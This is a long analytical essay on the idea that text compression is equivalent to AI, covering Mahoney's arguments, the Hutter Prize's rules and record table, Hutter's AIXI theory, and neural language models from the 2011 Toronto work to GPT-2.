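Mahoney now called text compression "AI-hard", by which he meant that solving one AI problem that involves reading or writing text is equivalent to solving all of them. He excluded vision and robotics, so his claim is narrower than one about general intelligence as a whole. Since the equivalence runs in both directions, "AI-complete" would be the better label in Yampolskiy's terms.

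His first argument for it comes from speech recognition. A recognizer receives a sound x and looks for the text s that most probably produced it. By Bayes' rule, the best choice is the text with the highest value of

P(x | s) · P(s)

The first factor describes how well the sound fits the text, and the second is the language model. The phrases "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound nearly the same, so the first factor is about the same for both. If the language model assigns the first phrase a probability a million times higher, the recognizer picks it. Mahoney noted that programs for reading handwriting, scanning printed pages and translating between languages must make the same kind of choice, so a better language model helps all of them.

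This shows that those tasks use a language model, but not that a perfect language model would solve them. A speech recognizer also needs the first factor, which depends on sounds and which text prediction does not directly supply. Mahoney's claim of equivalence is therefore too strong for speech and scanned pages, but more plausible for translation, where both the input and output are text.

His second argument concerns the Turing test. Suppose that a machine can compute P(s), the probability that people produce the text s, for every s. For any question q and answer a, it can then compute

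P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. For example, suppose that one chat in a million opens with "What color is the sky?" and that eight in ten million open with the same question followed by "Blue". The machine divides the second number by the first and answers "Blue" with a probability of 0.8. For later questions, q stands for the whole conversation so far. The machine's answers then have the same distribution as a human's, so the judge can't tell the two apart.

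Mahoney had sketched this argument a year earlier in a newsgroup on data compression, where *The C-Prize* (Bowery, 2005) had proposed a prize for compressing a large body of text. He called it "a simple proof" and said he was glossing over some assumptions. The formula is just the definition of conditional probability, so the proof depends entirely on those assumptions.

### Whether the assumptions hold

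The argument assumes that human conversation comes from a single distribution P, but people give different answers to questions such as where they grew up. Mahoney replied that a judge expects such differences and won't penalize the machine for them. A better defense follows from his formula. Because q contains the whole conversation, a machine that has said it grew up in Glasgow will then answer as someone from Glasgow would. It behaves like a person drawn at random from the population, which is enough for the game.

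Mahoney also assumed that people implicitly know P, the probability distribution of human text, because their speech and writing follow it by definition. That reasoning fails, since a coin lands heads half the time without knowing any probabilities. A person who writes like other people can still be poor at estimating what others will write. The betting experiments also suggest this, since the committee predicted better than its best member. Elsewhere on the page, Mahoney said that no two people would agree exactly on the probabilities of all texts, and that one person's probabilities change as the person learns and forgets.

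In 1999 Mahoney had called optimal compression harder than AI. In 2006 he called text compression "only as hard as AI" and took the human brain as a sign that it is possible. The earlier statement is about a program that reaches the entropy of the text, while the later one is about a program that only predicts as well as a person. Text written by chemists, poets and lawyers draws on more knowledge than any of them has, so a program that reached its entropy would probably have to predict better than any single reader. That is close to the ceiling claim, although Mahoney did not develop it. He did raise the subject in his exchange with Bowery, asking how people would know when computers were smarter than humans. Bowery guessed that such computers would compress better than humans with comparable knowledge, but admitted that he didn't know how much humans can compress.

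Mahoney's second explicit assumption is that the judge recognizes human answers by the same P. If the judge is worse at this than the human contestant is at producing them, the machine benefits, as in the tea example with the mistaken judge. But the judge can also make the test harder for the machine by choosing the questions. A puzzle about stacking eggs and books might appear once in ten million characters of ordinary text. At one bit per character, a model that uses 20 more bits than necessary on the puzzle has a total score only 0.0002 percent worse, but the judge can ask only such puzzles. The proof holds for a perfect model, which has no weak spots, but it offers little assurance about a model that is only very good.

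The argument also depends on which text is compressed. In 2005 Mahoney specified that P should be the distribution over chat sessions, but the benchmark used Wikipedia. He granted that Wikipedia does not represent all human communication but thought it "close enough". An excellent model of encyclopedia articles might still be poor at predicting how people joke or dodge questions. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) avoids this problem by imagining a compression test on a very large collection of dialogue. It argues that a machine fails the Turing test when it produces sentences that would be improbable for a human, so extremely good compression of dialogue implies the ability to pass.

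Mahoney's argument also assumes that a machine can compute P(s). He did not claim to know how, and said that researchers lacked an explicit way to calculate it. He argued only about the model's size. Turing had guessed in 1950 that a machine would need 10⁹ bits of memory to pass his test, and the psychologist Thomas Landauer had estimated in 1986 that people hold about as much in long-term memory. These figures suggest that the model could fit in a computer, but they don't show how long it would take to find or run.

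In *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, Bowery (2006) posted part of the *Rationale* to an AI newsgroup. David Kinny immediately objected that Hutter's theorem, which links ideal behavior to finding the shortest program, relies on a search too slow to be relevant to AI with realistic resources. Mahoney answered that the prize served the "lesser goal of language modeling", an approach he called "admittedly controversial". He thereby gave up the theorem as evidence that anyone could build a machine that behaves ideally, and was left with only the argument from P(s).

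Mahoney's argument treats matching human answers as a sign of intelligence, an assumption he took from Turing, so the standard objections to the Turing test also apply to it. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, report the criticism that the test mainly measures deceptive mimicry. *Universal Intelligence* points out that a machine without intelligence could in theory pass consistently, and that the same complaint applies to any test based only on outward behavior.

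A machine with M = L would also copy human mistakes. If 30 percent of people get a multiplication wrong, the machine gets it wrong 30 percent of the time. But if the same model always gave the most likely answer, it would always get this question right. This strategy wins the imitation game unfairly, but it is useful when the goal is correct answers, except on questions that most people get wrong.

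### Objections he answered

Mahoney answered the objection that people are intelligent yet can't compress text by dividing compression into two tasks. The hard one is judging that "roses are red" is more probable than "roses are rod" or "roses red are", which people do easily. The other is turning probabilities into a code. Arithmetic coding makes this simple for a computer, which is deterministic and can repeat its predictions exactly when it decodes. People can't repeat theirs exactly because their brains are noisy and change over time. For the same reason, Shannon had to imagine an identical twin who would make the same predictions.

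The answer is convincing about coding, and it means that researchers have to measure people by having them guess or bet on the next letter, as Shannon and his successors did. Mahoney conceded that no one had done this for the benchmark's text, so the contest had no human score for programs to beat.

Another objection is that intelligence involves keeping the gist of a text and discarding the wording, which lossless compression does not allow. Mahoney agreed that a program that could do this would be a powerful demonstration of AI. But human judges would have to decide whether the gist had survived, and the gain in compression would be small. If an idea can be expressed in 1,000 equally likely ways, leaving out the choice of wording saves log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

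Mahoney also considered knowledge that people don't acquire through language. People learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, but a blind person can learn it by being told and can then answer a question about it correctly. He concluded that a learner can acquire verbally any knowledge that a verbal test can probe. He gave swimming, recognizing a particular face and recognizing a new smell as examples of knowledge that has to come from experience, and he couldn't think of a verbal test for any of them.

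This defends the claim within the limits he had set, since he had left vision and robotics out of the class from the start. It does less to show that written text contains enough of what people know. Someone describing the sky to a blind person knows what to explain, but writers leave out whatever they expect readers to have seen for themselves.

### An open question about learning

Even if predicting text requires intelligence, a program may not be able to acquire that intelligence from text. Mahoney wrote that it was "an open question" whether a language model can be learned solely from unlabeled text. He preferred learning to writing knowledge into programs by hand, because researchers had tried that for 50 years and had always failed. His example was Cyc, a 22-year-old project to encode common sense.

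Latent semantic analysis could already learn from raw text which words are related, based on how often they occur near each other. If "star" appears near "moon" in one place and "moon" near "night" in another, the method can predict "night" after "star" without having seen the two together. Mahoney wrote that learning grammar remained difficult.

In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, earlier work for his dissertation, Mahoney compared the sizes of more than 30 published language models with their scores in bits per character. The trend suggested that a model would reach Shannon's range for people after training on between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters. He took this as a sign that the AI problem was close to being solved. He also warned that a trend was hard to make out because different researchers had built the models in different ways, and that the human range itself was uncertain. He later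 moved to a topic that he found less interesting but could get funding for.

In the *Rationale*, Mahoney recommended against using more training text, although the forecast seems to favor it. He limited the benchmark to a gigabyte, roughly the amount of language he thought a person processes in a lifetime. He expected far more text to produce worse models because a program could estimate the probability of a sentence by counting how often it occurs, whereas people judge sentences they have never seen by applying rules of grammar and meaning. He advised limiting only the data and letting programs use more memory and computing time as hardware improved.

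## The Hutter Prize, 2006 to today

Mahoney's benchmark ranked compression programs but offered no prize money. Bowery, who had suggested Wikipedia as the text for his C-Prize, took the idea to Marcus Hutter, a researcher at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Switzerland. Hutter committed 50,000 euros, and the contest was named after him. In *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*, Bowery (2006) told AI researchers that they finally had an "objective and rigorously validated measure" of how intelligent their machines were.

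### The rules and the money

Contestants had to compress a single file, enwik8. It holds the first 100 million bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia dated March 3, 2006, as Mahoney (2006), in *About the Test Data*, explains. The score was the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that restores it. If Z is the prize fund, L the previous record and S the new one, the winner receives

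Z · (L − S) / L

Improvements of less than 1 percent earn nothing. Alexander Ratushnyak won the first award, 3,416 euros, in September 2006 by reducing the total from 18,324,887 bytes to 17,073,018, an improvement of 6.8 percent. These figures and the later records come from the Hutter Prize's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*.

Mahoney had wanted a file ten times as large, for the reasons he gave in the *Rationale*. Hutter preferred 100 megabytes so that more people could take part, since many standard compressors crashed on a gigabyte and he expected clever programs to be slow even on a small file. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* also explains that he limits memory and computing time to reward better algorithms rather than bigger budgets. Ratushnyak had no suitable computer at home, so he cycled about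 eight kilometers to use one with 512 megabytes of memory. He usually tested his ideas on a 5-megabyte piece of the file.

In February 2020 Hutter raised the fund to 500,000 euros and replaced the file with enwik9, the first billion bytes of the same copy of Wikipedia. In *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, Bowery (2020) called the contest an advance over the Turing test because it rewards gradual progress, while the Turing test gives only a pass or a fail. Under the current Hutter Prize rules, the score also includes the size of the compressor, which stops contestants from hiding precomputed results in it. Programs may use 10 gigabytes of memory and roughly 50 hours on an ordinary processor, but no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks. A program may be tuned to this one file, even if it fails on every other. Contestants must now publish their source code, which Ratushnyak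 had not done for his winning entries.

Nobody beat the starting record for more than a year. The prize page lists eight awards up to September 2024, worth about 38,000 euros in all.

### Short programs and the ideal agent

The theory behind the prize starts from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Hutter illustrates the idea with a sequence of 1,000 digits beginning 14159. Someone who recognizes the decimals of π can both compress the sequence and predict the next digit, neither of which is possible without seeing a pattern.

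Solomonoff induction, as the method is now called, applies this to any sequence. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. The probability of a next symbol is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs printing that symbol next. Suppose the data are the first 1,000 digits of π, which take about 3,300 bits to store. If a program that calculates π takes 1,000 bits, it outweighs any program that stores the digits by a factor of about 2²³⁰⁰, so the method predicts the next digit with near certainty. A short program that prints a text is a compressed form of that text, so the best compressions have the most influence on the prediction.

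Hutter extended this from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, exchanges messages with an unknown environment and receives a reward at each step. It considers every program that could be producing what it has observed, gives shorter ones more weight as Solomonoff did, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

For example, suppose an agent has pressed a red button ten times and received a coin each time, but has never received one from a blue button. A 20-bit program that always gives a coin for red fits this record. So does a 30-bit program that gives a coin for the first ten red presses and then only for blue. The shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only candidates, the agent would expect about 0.999 coins from pressing red again and would press it.

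### What Hutter proved and what the slogan claims

In the *Rationale*, under the heading "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence", Mahoney summarized Hutter's result as a proof that a goal-seeking agent in an unknown environment behaves optimally by guessing that the shortest program consistent with its observations controls the environment. (AIXI actually weighs all the consistent programs and gives the shortest the most weight.) The proof covers any environment that a computer can simulate.

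No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for a text is uncomputable. Mahoney gives a short proof. Suppose a program could calculate the length of the shortest program that prints any given text. Then a small program could go through all possible texts in order and print the first one whose shortest program is at least 10,000 bits long. But the small program is itself far shorter than 10,000 bits and prints that text, which is a contradiction.

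Hutter also described a version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to a length l and a running time t. Its computing time grows in proportion to t · 2ˡ. Mahoney's page prints l as a factor instead of an exponent, an error that David Kinny corrected in the newsgroup. The winning entry of May 2007 was about 132 million bits long, so searching this way for a shorter one would mean going through around 2 to the power of 132 million candidates.

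The preference for short programs also needs defending. Mahoney argued that the probabilities of infinitely many programs can only add up to 1 if longer programs are, on the whole, less probable. In the discussion that Bowery started, Dmitry Kazakov replied that for any length N there are probability distributions under which every program shorter than N is wrong. He was right that Mahoney's argument only shows that probabilities must shrink eventually, which is no reason to prefer a 20-bit explanation to a 30-bit one. The usual defense of Solomonoff's weights is that the choice of weights matters less as observations accumulate.

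Even if the theory is correct, a large gap remains between it and compressing a file of English. The theorem is about an agent that acts and receives rewards, whereas a compressor only predicts. Hutter informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and says that his theory needs both compression and planning. The theory also describes an ideal limit, and does not show that a program that compresses Wikipedia 3 percent better is any closer to that limit in a way that matters for intelligence, since the improvement may come from the layout of Wikipedia's tables.

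One of Hutter's own examples suggests that the shortest program that prints the enwik9 file need not be a learned model of language. If the universe runs on simple computable laws, a program that simulates the whole universe, finds the file in it and prints it might take only a few kilobytes. But the program would need an absurd amount of computing time, and nobody could use it to hold a conversation. A learned model of language is a good way to compress text when computing time is limited.

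Mahoney did not accept the slogan in both directions either. Five days before Bowery posted the passage under that title, Mahoney wrote in Bowery's earlier discussion that compression implies AI but AI does not imply compression, because the human brain can't repeat its calculations exactly. In the same discussion, Ted Dunning asked why the prize's theory was news, since statisticians had long known that a model gives the shortest code when its probabilities are correct. Mahoney credited that result to Shannon in 1948 and said Hutter had proved something else. But the older result is enough to justify scoring language models by compression, so the contest doesn't depend on AIXI.

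### The "AI threshold" of July 2007

Ratushnyak's second winning program, paq8hp12, reduced the total to 16,481,655 bytes in May 2007. A byte is 8 bits, and the file has 100 million bytes, nearly all of them one character each, so the score is

16,481,655 × 8 / 100,000,000 ≈ 1.319 bits per character

That July the technology news site Slashdot ran Baldrson's story *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*. It put human performance at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, citing Shannon, and Cover and King, and predicted that the next winner would probably reach this range. The next winner, Ratushnyak's decomp8, did so in May 2009 with a score of 1.276, but no one claimed that it had achieved AI.

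The headline's arithmetic was loose, since 1.319 is about 1.5 percent above 1.3. A bigger mistake was treating 1.3, the easiest figure in Shannon's range for a machine to reach, as a pass mark, because the organizers had not set one. When Kinny complained in 2006 that nobody could tell what passing the test meant, Mahoney replied that they did not know what level of compression was needed, so the prize could only reward improvements on the previous record.

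Readers of the Slashdot story raised objections that still apply. One said that predicting text might take either a great deal of knowledge about the world or many statistics derived from it, and that people can do far more with the knowledge. Another pointed out that these programs came with a dictionary of English words, which their programmers had arranged to suit the file. This reader would have called the result AI only if the program had worked out the file's structure and the best arrangement for itself. Kinny had made the same complaint more bluntly the year before, calling the contest a test of compression programmers rather than of AI programs.

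### The records since then

The table converts the records on the prize page into bits per character. (For 2009 and 2017 the page itself gives 1.278 and 1.225, slightly more than its byte counts imply.)

| Date | Program | File | Total bytes | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | paq8f (starting record) | 100 MB | 18,324,887 | 1.466 |
| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | 100 MB | 17,073,018 | 1.366 |
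| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | 100 MB | 16,481,655 | 1.319 |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | 100 MB | 15,949,688 | 1.276 |
| November 2017 | phda9 | 100 MB | 15,284,944 | 1.223 |
| July 2019 | phda9 1.8 (starting record) | 1 GB | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | starlit | 1 GB | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
| July 2023 | fast-cmix | 1 GB | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | 1 GB | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
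| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 1 GB | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |

The drop from 1.223 to 0.933 comes mostly from the change of file. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which has no prize and looser limits, lists phda9 1.8 at 1.20 bits per character on the smaller file and 0.93 on the larger one. A program that learns as it reads has more to learn from in a longer file, and the added text may also be more repetitive.

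Contestants were still building on these programs in 2026. One submission that year, *cmix-obias*, added small neural networks to code descended from fx2-cmix. As of April 2026, the prize page listed no award after the one for fx2-cmix.

The winning programs combine many simple predictors. One might use the last few letters, another the previous word, and a third the same position in the row above in a table. Each estimates the probability that the next bit of the file is a 1, and the program averages the estimates. After seeing the actual bit, it gives more weight to the predictors that were right in similar situations. The changes that won the 2024 prize for *fx2-cmix* included a better order for the articles, a dictionary step and some simple language processing. In the talk *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026), a computational linguist at the Technical University of Munich, says this processing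 identifies parts of speech, reduces words to their stems and marks very common words.

Programs nobody calls intelligent have therefore gone well below the 2007 "threshold", but that threshold may have been set in the wrong place. Unlike the letters and spaces that Shannon's subjects guessed, enwik9 has capitals, digits and punctuation, and only about 75 percent of it is clean text. The rest is tables, links and markup tags, many of which follow rigid patterns that a program can predict easily.

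Mahoney estimated that capitals and punctuation add about 0.25 bits per character for good compressors. If they add as much for people, Shannon's upper bound rises to about 1.55, which the starting program of March 2006 had beaten before the contest opened. Mahoney's estimate for English rises from about 1 bit to 1.25, which phda9 beat in 2017. Shannon's lower bound rises from 0.6 to 0.85, which no winner has reached. The figure the programs needed to beat depends on how well people would predict this file, and Mahoney had conceded that nobody had measured that.

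So the records can't show that a machine has matched people on this text. A score near Shannon's upper bound isn't evidence of general intelligence, and better engineering can keep shrinking the file with little gain in understanding. The records don't refute the hardness claim, because it concerns predicting text as well as possible, and nobody knows how far below 0.886 bits per character that would be. But a supporter who lowers the threshold after each record needs an independent reason for the new figure.

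Hutter still connects the contest to human performance. He takes Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character to suggest that people might compress enwik9 to 75 megabytes, and says that most people would accept a program that beats humans on such text as generally intelligent. Shannon's figure is a lower bound on the entropy of plain letters, and enwik9 is full of markup, so 75 megabytes is a reasonable target for a contest but not a measurement of what people can do.

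### Pogo sticks and the price of understanding

Ben Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher, replied to Mahoney that April on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He accepted that "awesome compression abilities" would be a good test for an advanced system. But he compared improving existing compressors step by step to trying to reach the moon by improving pogo sticks, and thought a different kind of architecture was needed.

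Goertzel thus accepted the hardness claim but denied that the contest's usual method would solve the problem. Mahoney had already conceded part of this in his message. He wrote that statistical language models had perhaps the understanding of a two- or three-year-old child, but that nothing better existed and that they learned thousands of times faster than people.

The records mostly support Goertzel. Contestants shrank the compressed size of the small file by 17 percent in the eleven years to 2017, and that of the large file by 5 percent in the five years after the 2019 starting record. The programs gained new parts but remained mixtures of simple predictors. His comparison fits the best results outside the contest less well, since they combine the old methods with neural networks.

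A related objection is that understanding may take more bits to encode than it saves. In 2006 Kinny argued that a purely statistical program should do best under the rules, because knowledge of meaning only makes the decompressor larger. Hutter answers with an exercise in which he deleted 12 words from a Wikipedia passage about web documents. Someone who merely matches patterns can guess that "HTML" and "XML" fill two of the gaps, because both words come before "documents" elsewhere in the passage. Another gap introduces a list of two items, so filling it with "two" requires counting, and some of the others require expertise in markup languages. Hutter concludes that the more a reader understands, the more words one can delete without loss.

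That is a good argument that understanding helps compression, but it leaves open whether the savings are large enough to offset the size of the added knowledge. On the 1-gigabyte file, a 10-megabyte store of facts and rules would have to save more than 0.08 bits per character, about 9 percent of the current record, to offset its own size. Fraser concludes that deep understanding does not save enough in this contest, because most of Wikipedia is fairly predictable without it. He adds that nobody knows whether the winning programs learn grammar and meaning or just formatting, and he suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9.

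Hutter expects programs that learn regularities from the file to beat programs with thousands of hand-written rules. A program that learns from the file also doesn't have to store most of what it learns, because the decompressor can learn the same regularities again as it restores the text. But it is then limited to what it can learn from that one gigabyte.

### Why large language models don't simply win

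Large language models predict text far better than the programs in the table, but their size rules them out. A model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, would be as large as enwik9. The Hutter Prize FAQ gives another reason for counting the model's size. A network trained on much of the internet has probably read Wikipedia, so its good predictions may come partly from memorization.

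Hutter points out a way around the size rule:

- Start with an untrained network, which a short program can describe completely.
- Predict the next piece of text and encode the actual piece using those predictions.
- Train the network on that piece and go on to the next.

The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and repeats every step, so the trained parameters don't have to be sent. This is slow. By January 2021 a network of this type had beaten the best conventional program by more than 3 percent, but it ran far over the contest's time limit. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, a similar program needed about a week on two powerful GPUs to reach that size. On the same benchmark, cmix-neif 2.0, which combines neural and conventional methods, had reached 89.35 megabytes, or 0.715 bits per character.

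Hutter excludes GPUs because they favor algorithms that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, and he doesn't want to discourage other ideas. He also argues that an algorithm that does well in 50 or 100 hours on one processor may do much more with a thousand times the resources.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that these rules exclude models of the scale at which AI now improves. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset its extra size. The essay calls the contest's theory impeccable but finds that in 20 years it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from the two files that researchers use as standard tests.

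It proposes to train systems on a public copy of Wikipedia and score them on later edits, which no model can have memorized. Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for improving on them. This would measure large models fairly. But the contest would no longer test how much a program can learn from a fixed gigabyte, starting from almost nothing. The organizers would also have to run every entry on new text, whereas anyone can now check a record by comparing two files.

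## Neural language models from 2011 to GPT-2

The Hutter Prize had little visible influence on mainstream AI, but some neural-network researchers took up the idea behind it. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), at the University of Toronto, trained a network to predict text one character at a time and cited the prize to explain why the task mattered. Ilya Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote its 2017 and 2019 papers on language models. The claim was only a remark in the introduction of the 2011 paper, but by the 2019 paper it had become an argument that researchers could test.

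### A citation of the prize in 2011

The three gave two practical reasons for predicting characters, smaller text files and easier typing for people with physical disabilities. Their third reason, which they called speculative, was that reaching the limit of text compression requires an understanding that is "equivalent to intelligence", and they cited Hutter's prize for this. They argued that vocabulary, syntax and simple associations (such as "milk" often following "cow") are enough for good compression, but that beyond a certain point any improvement has to come from a deeper understanding of the text's meaning.

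The remark about the limit is the hardness claim, supported by a citation rather than an argument. The remark about a certain point goes further because it covers scores short of the limit, but it comes with no estimate of where that point lies. If such a point exists, the Hutter Prize programs have probably not reached it, since better engineering still improves their scores.

The Toronto network was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state and updates it after every character. It uses the updated state to calculate a probability for each possible next character. Sutskever and his co-authors also let the current character control how the old state affects the new one. For example, "fix" and "break" can both put the network into a state that indicates a possible verb stem. If the next character is "i", the combination makes "n" likely, as in "fixing"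 and "breaking". The network had 4.9 million parameters and took five days to train on eight GPUs.

Its main competitor was paq8hp12, the program that had won the Hutter Prize in May 2007, run here without its built-in English dictionary. Both learned from about 100 megabytes of one kind of text and then predicted 10 million more characters of the same kind. The scores are in bits per character.

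| Text | Neural network | paq8hp12 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, without markup | 1.60 | 1.51 |
| *New York Times* articles | 1.48 | 1.38 |
| Machine learning papers | 1.31 | 1.22 |

The prize program scored better every time, but the network had learned a pattern that the program had not. In machine learning papers, "(ABC et al" is usually followed by a comma and a year, while "ABC et al" without the opening bracket is usually followed by a year in brackets. The network made this distinction for an author name it had never seen. The prize program did not, because it relies on exact matches with earlier text. The network could also close brackets and quotation marks opened 30 characters earlier. Skills like these affect few characters, so they have little effect on the average score. The comparison is an early sign that a program can score better in bits per character while having learned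 less about the structure of a text.

Sutskever, Martens and Hinton ended their 2011 paper by suggesting that brute force alone, in networks with millions of units and billions of connections, might bring better performance. This is a cautious version of the learnability claim, about predicting text rather than general intelligence. Their results supported it only indirectly. Training on ten times as much Wikipedia text lowered the error only from 1.60 to 1.55 bits per character, which they took to mean that 100 megabytes were already enough for a network of that size. A larger network might have gained more from the extra text, but they had not trained one.

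### The sentiment neuron

Graves, also at Toronto, used a recurrent network called long short-term memory (LSTM), whose units can hold information over many steps. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* showed that such a network can produce realistic handwriting as well as text by predicting one data point at a time. OpenAI's researchers then asked what else a network learns while it learns to predict.

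In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes. They mentioned the Hutter Prize only as the source of a standard Wikipedia dataset, which they didn't use because scores on such small datasets depend mainly on techniques that prevent memorization. Mahoney, by contrast, had advised limiting the training text to a gigabyte. Training took a month on four GPUs, and the network reached 1.12 bits per byte on reviews.

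During this training the network received no information about whether a review was favorable, apart from the text itself. The researchers then tested it as follows:

- Feed a new review to the network and record the final values of its 4,096 units.
- Use a small set of reviews with labels, "positive" or "negative", to train a simple classifier on those values. The network itself stays as it is.
- Measure how often the classifier is right on other reviews.

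On a standard set of sentences from movie reviews, the classifier was 91.8 percent accurate, compared with 90.2 percent for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. It needed only a few hundred labeled sentences to beat all earlier results. The classifier relied mostly on a single unit, which researchers call the "sentiment neuron". On a set of longer movie reviews, that unit alone gave 92.3 percent accuracy, and all 4,096 units together gave 92.9 percent.

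They also used the unit to steer the network's output. With its value fixed at +1, the network wrote reviews like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken products. The complaints sometimes contained praise. They suspected that this came from the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever called it an open question why the network concentrated sentiment in one unit, but suggested that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of a review. After "I sent it back after two days", for example, "disappointed" is more likely than "delighted", and a network that keeps track of the reviewer's sentiment can use it to predict words throughout the review.

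This is evidence for the learnability claim on a small scale, because the network was trained to predict the next character and acquired a feature that people would describe in terms of meaning. But the training used 38 billion bytes of one kind of text, and the feature didn't carry over well to other kinds. On a large set of Yelp reviews, which are about businesses rather than products, the classifier reached 95.2 percent, slightly below a linear classifier that uses only the most frequent short word sequences. The network did clearly worse than earlier systems on a test of whether two sentences from picture and video captions have related meanings. Radford and colleagues concluded that a network trained on product reviews can't be expected to represent captions precisely, and recommended training on a wider mix of text.

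### Why perfect prediction includes translation

OpenAI followed that recommendation in GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as the Toronto network had. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network in which each position can draw directly on earlier positions instead of relying on one hidden state passed from step to step. Its training text was 40 gigabytes from about 8 million web pages, found through links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and at least three other users had approved. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI stressed that it had trained GPT-2 simply to predict the next word. The company withheld the full model because it feared malicious uses.

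The paper about the model, by Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, contains a short argument for why prediction should be enough to learn other tasks. Normally, researchers teach a program to translate by supervised training, which means giving it English sentences with their French translations and scoring only the French that it produces. But someone can also write each example as a single piece of text consisting of an instruction t ("translate to French"), an English sentence e and its French translation f. A language model is scored on all three parts:

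−log₂ P(t, e, f) = −log₂ P(t) − log₂ P(e | t) − log₂ P(f | t, e)

Supervised training minimizes only the last term, the bits needed to predict the French sentence. Suppose the best possible averages are 8 bits for the instruction, 60 for the English sentence and 15 for the French one. The French figure isn't zero because most sentences have several good translations. The best possible total is then 83 bits. A model that averages more than 15 bits on the French can't make up for it on the instruction or the English, because 8 and 60 are already the minimums. A model that averages 83 bits in total must therefore predict the French as well as the best possible translation program.

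Radford and colleagues state this in terms of the global minimum, the lowest score any model could reach. A model that reaches the global minimum on the prediction task also reaches it on the translation task. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model could score 15 bits on the French and 100 on the English, making it an excellent translator and a poor language model. Predicting the whole text is therefore at least as hard as translating. The same reasoning applies to any task that can be written as text with its answer, such as summarizing an article or answering questions about it.

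This is the step Mahoney took when he derived answers from P(qa) / P(q), except that the output is a translation instead of a reply to a judge. It supports a more useful form of the hardness claim, which replaces "the AI problem" with specific tasks that researchers can test one by one. The argument's strength depends on what the text contains. In the artificial case above, the text is a collection of correct translations. On web text, a model has to predict whatever people write after "which translates as", including bad translations, so it gets the best possible score by imitating web authors faithfully. The argument also doesn't cover tasks that never appear in the text.

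The argument leaves the learnability claim open, as the researchers acknowledged. They wrote that the problem "becomes whether we are able to, in practice, optimize the unsupervised objective to convergence", that is, train a model until it reaches the minimum. In preliminary experiments with tasks written as text, sufficiently large language models learned several tasks at once, but much more slowly than with supervised training.

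The figures for GPT-2's training text suggest one reason for this. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes, or one byte in 4,000. A model that wasted a whole bit on every byte of that French would score only 0.00025 bits per byte worse overall. Supervised training on translations would penalize that waste heavily, while ordinary language modeling barely penalizes it. A later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, considers an extreme version of the problem, in which most of the abilities that people mean by general intelligence appear only as a model closes the last tiny gap between its score and the entropy of text. The global-minimum argument would then be true but of no practical use, because nobody could train a model that far.

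### What GPT-2 could do

Radford and colleagues guessed that a large enough model would start to learn the tasks that web pages happen to demonstrate, because doing so improves its predictions. For example, the training text demonstrates translation in sentences such as "I hate the word 'perfume'. It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum'." To test this, they gave GPT-2 tasks without any further training, a setup called zero-shot. They wrote each task as a text whose natural continuation is the answer. For summaries, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. For translation, they wrote a few pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", then a new English sentence and an equals sign.

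In the table, F1, ROUGE and BLEU are scores from 0 to 100 for how closely an answer, a summary or a translation matches versions written by people.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Missing common noun in a children's book, ten choices | 93.3% | 85.7%, previous best |
| Last word of a passage that requires long context | 63.2% | 59.2%, previous best |
| Ambiguous references that take common sense to resolve | 70.7% | about 64%, previous best |
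| Questions about a document (F1) | 55 | 89, people |
| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0, three random sentences from the article |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5, best system trained without translated pairs |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | slightly higher for replacing each word using a word list |
| Factual questions without documents | 4.1% | 30 to 50%, systems that search documents |

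GPT-2 did best on the first three tasks, which require picking the most probable word or reading, which is close to what it was trained to do. It did worse the further a task was from its training. Its summaries got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash, and were barely better than random sentences. In reading comprehension, it often answered a "who" question with any name from the document. It answered "Montana" when asked which state forms Montana's western boundary.

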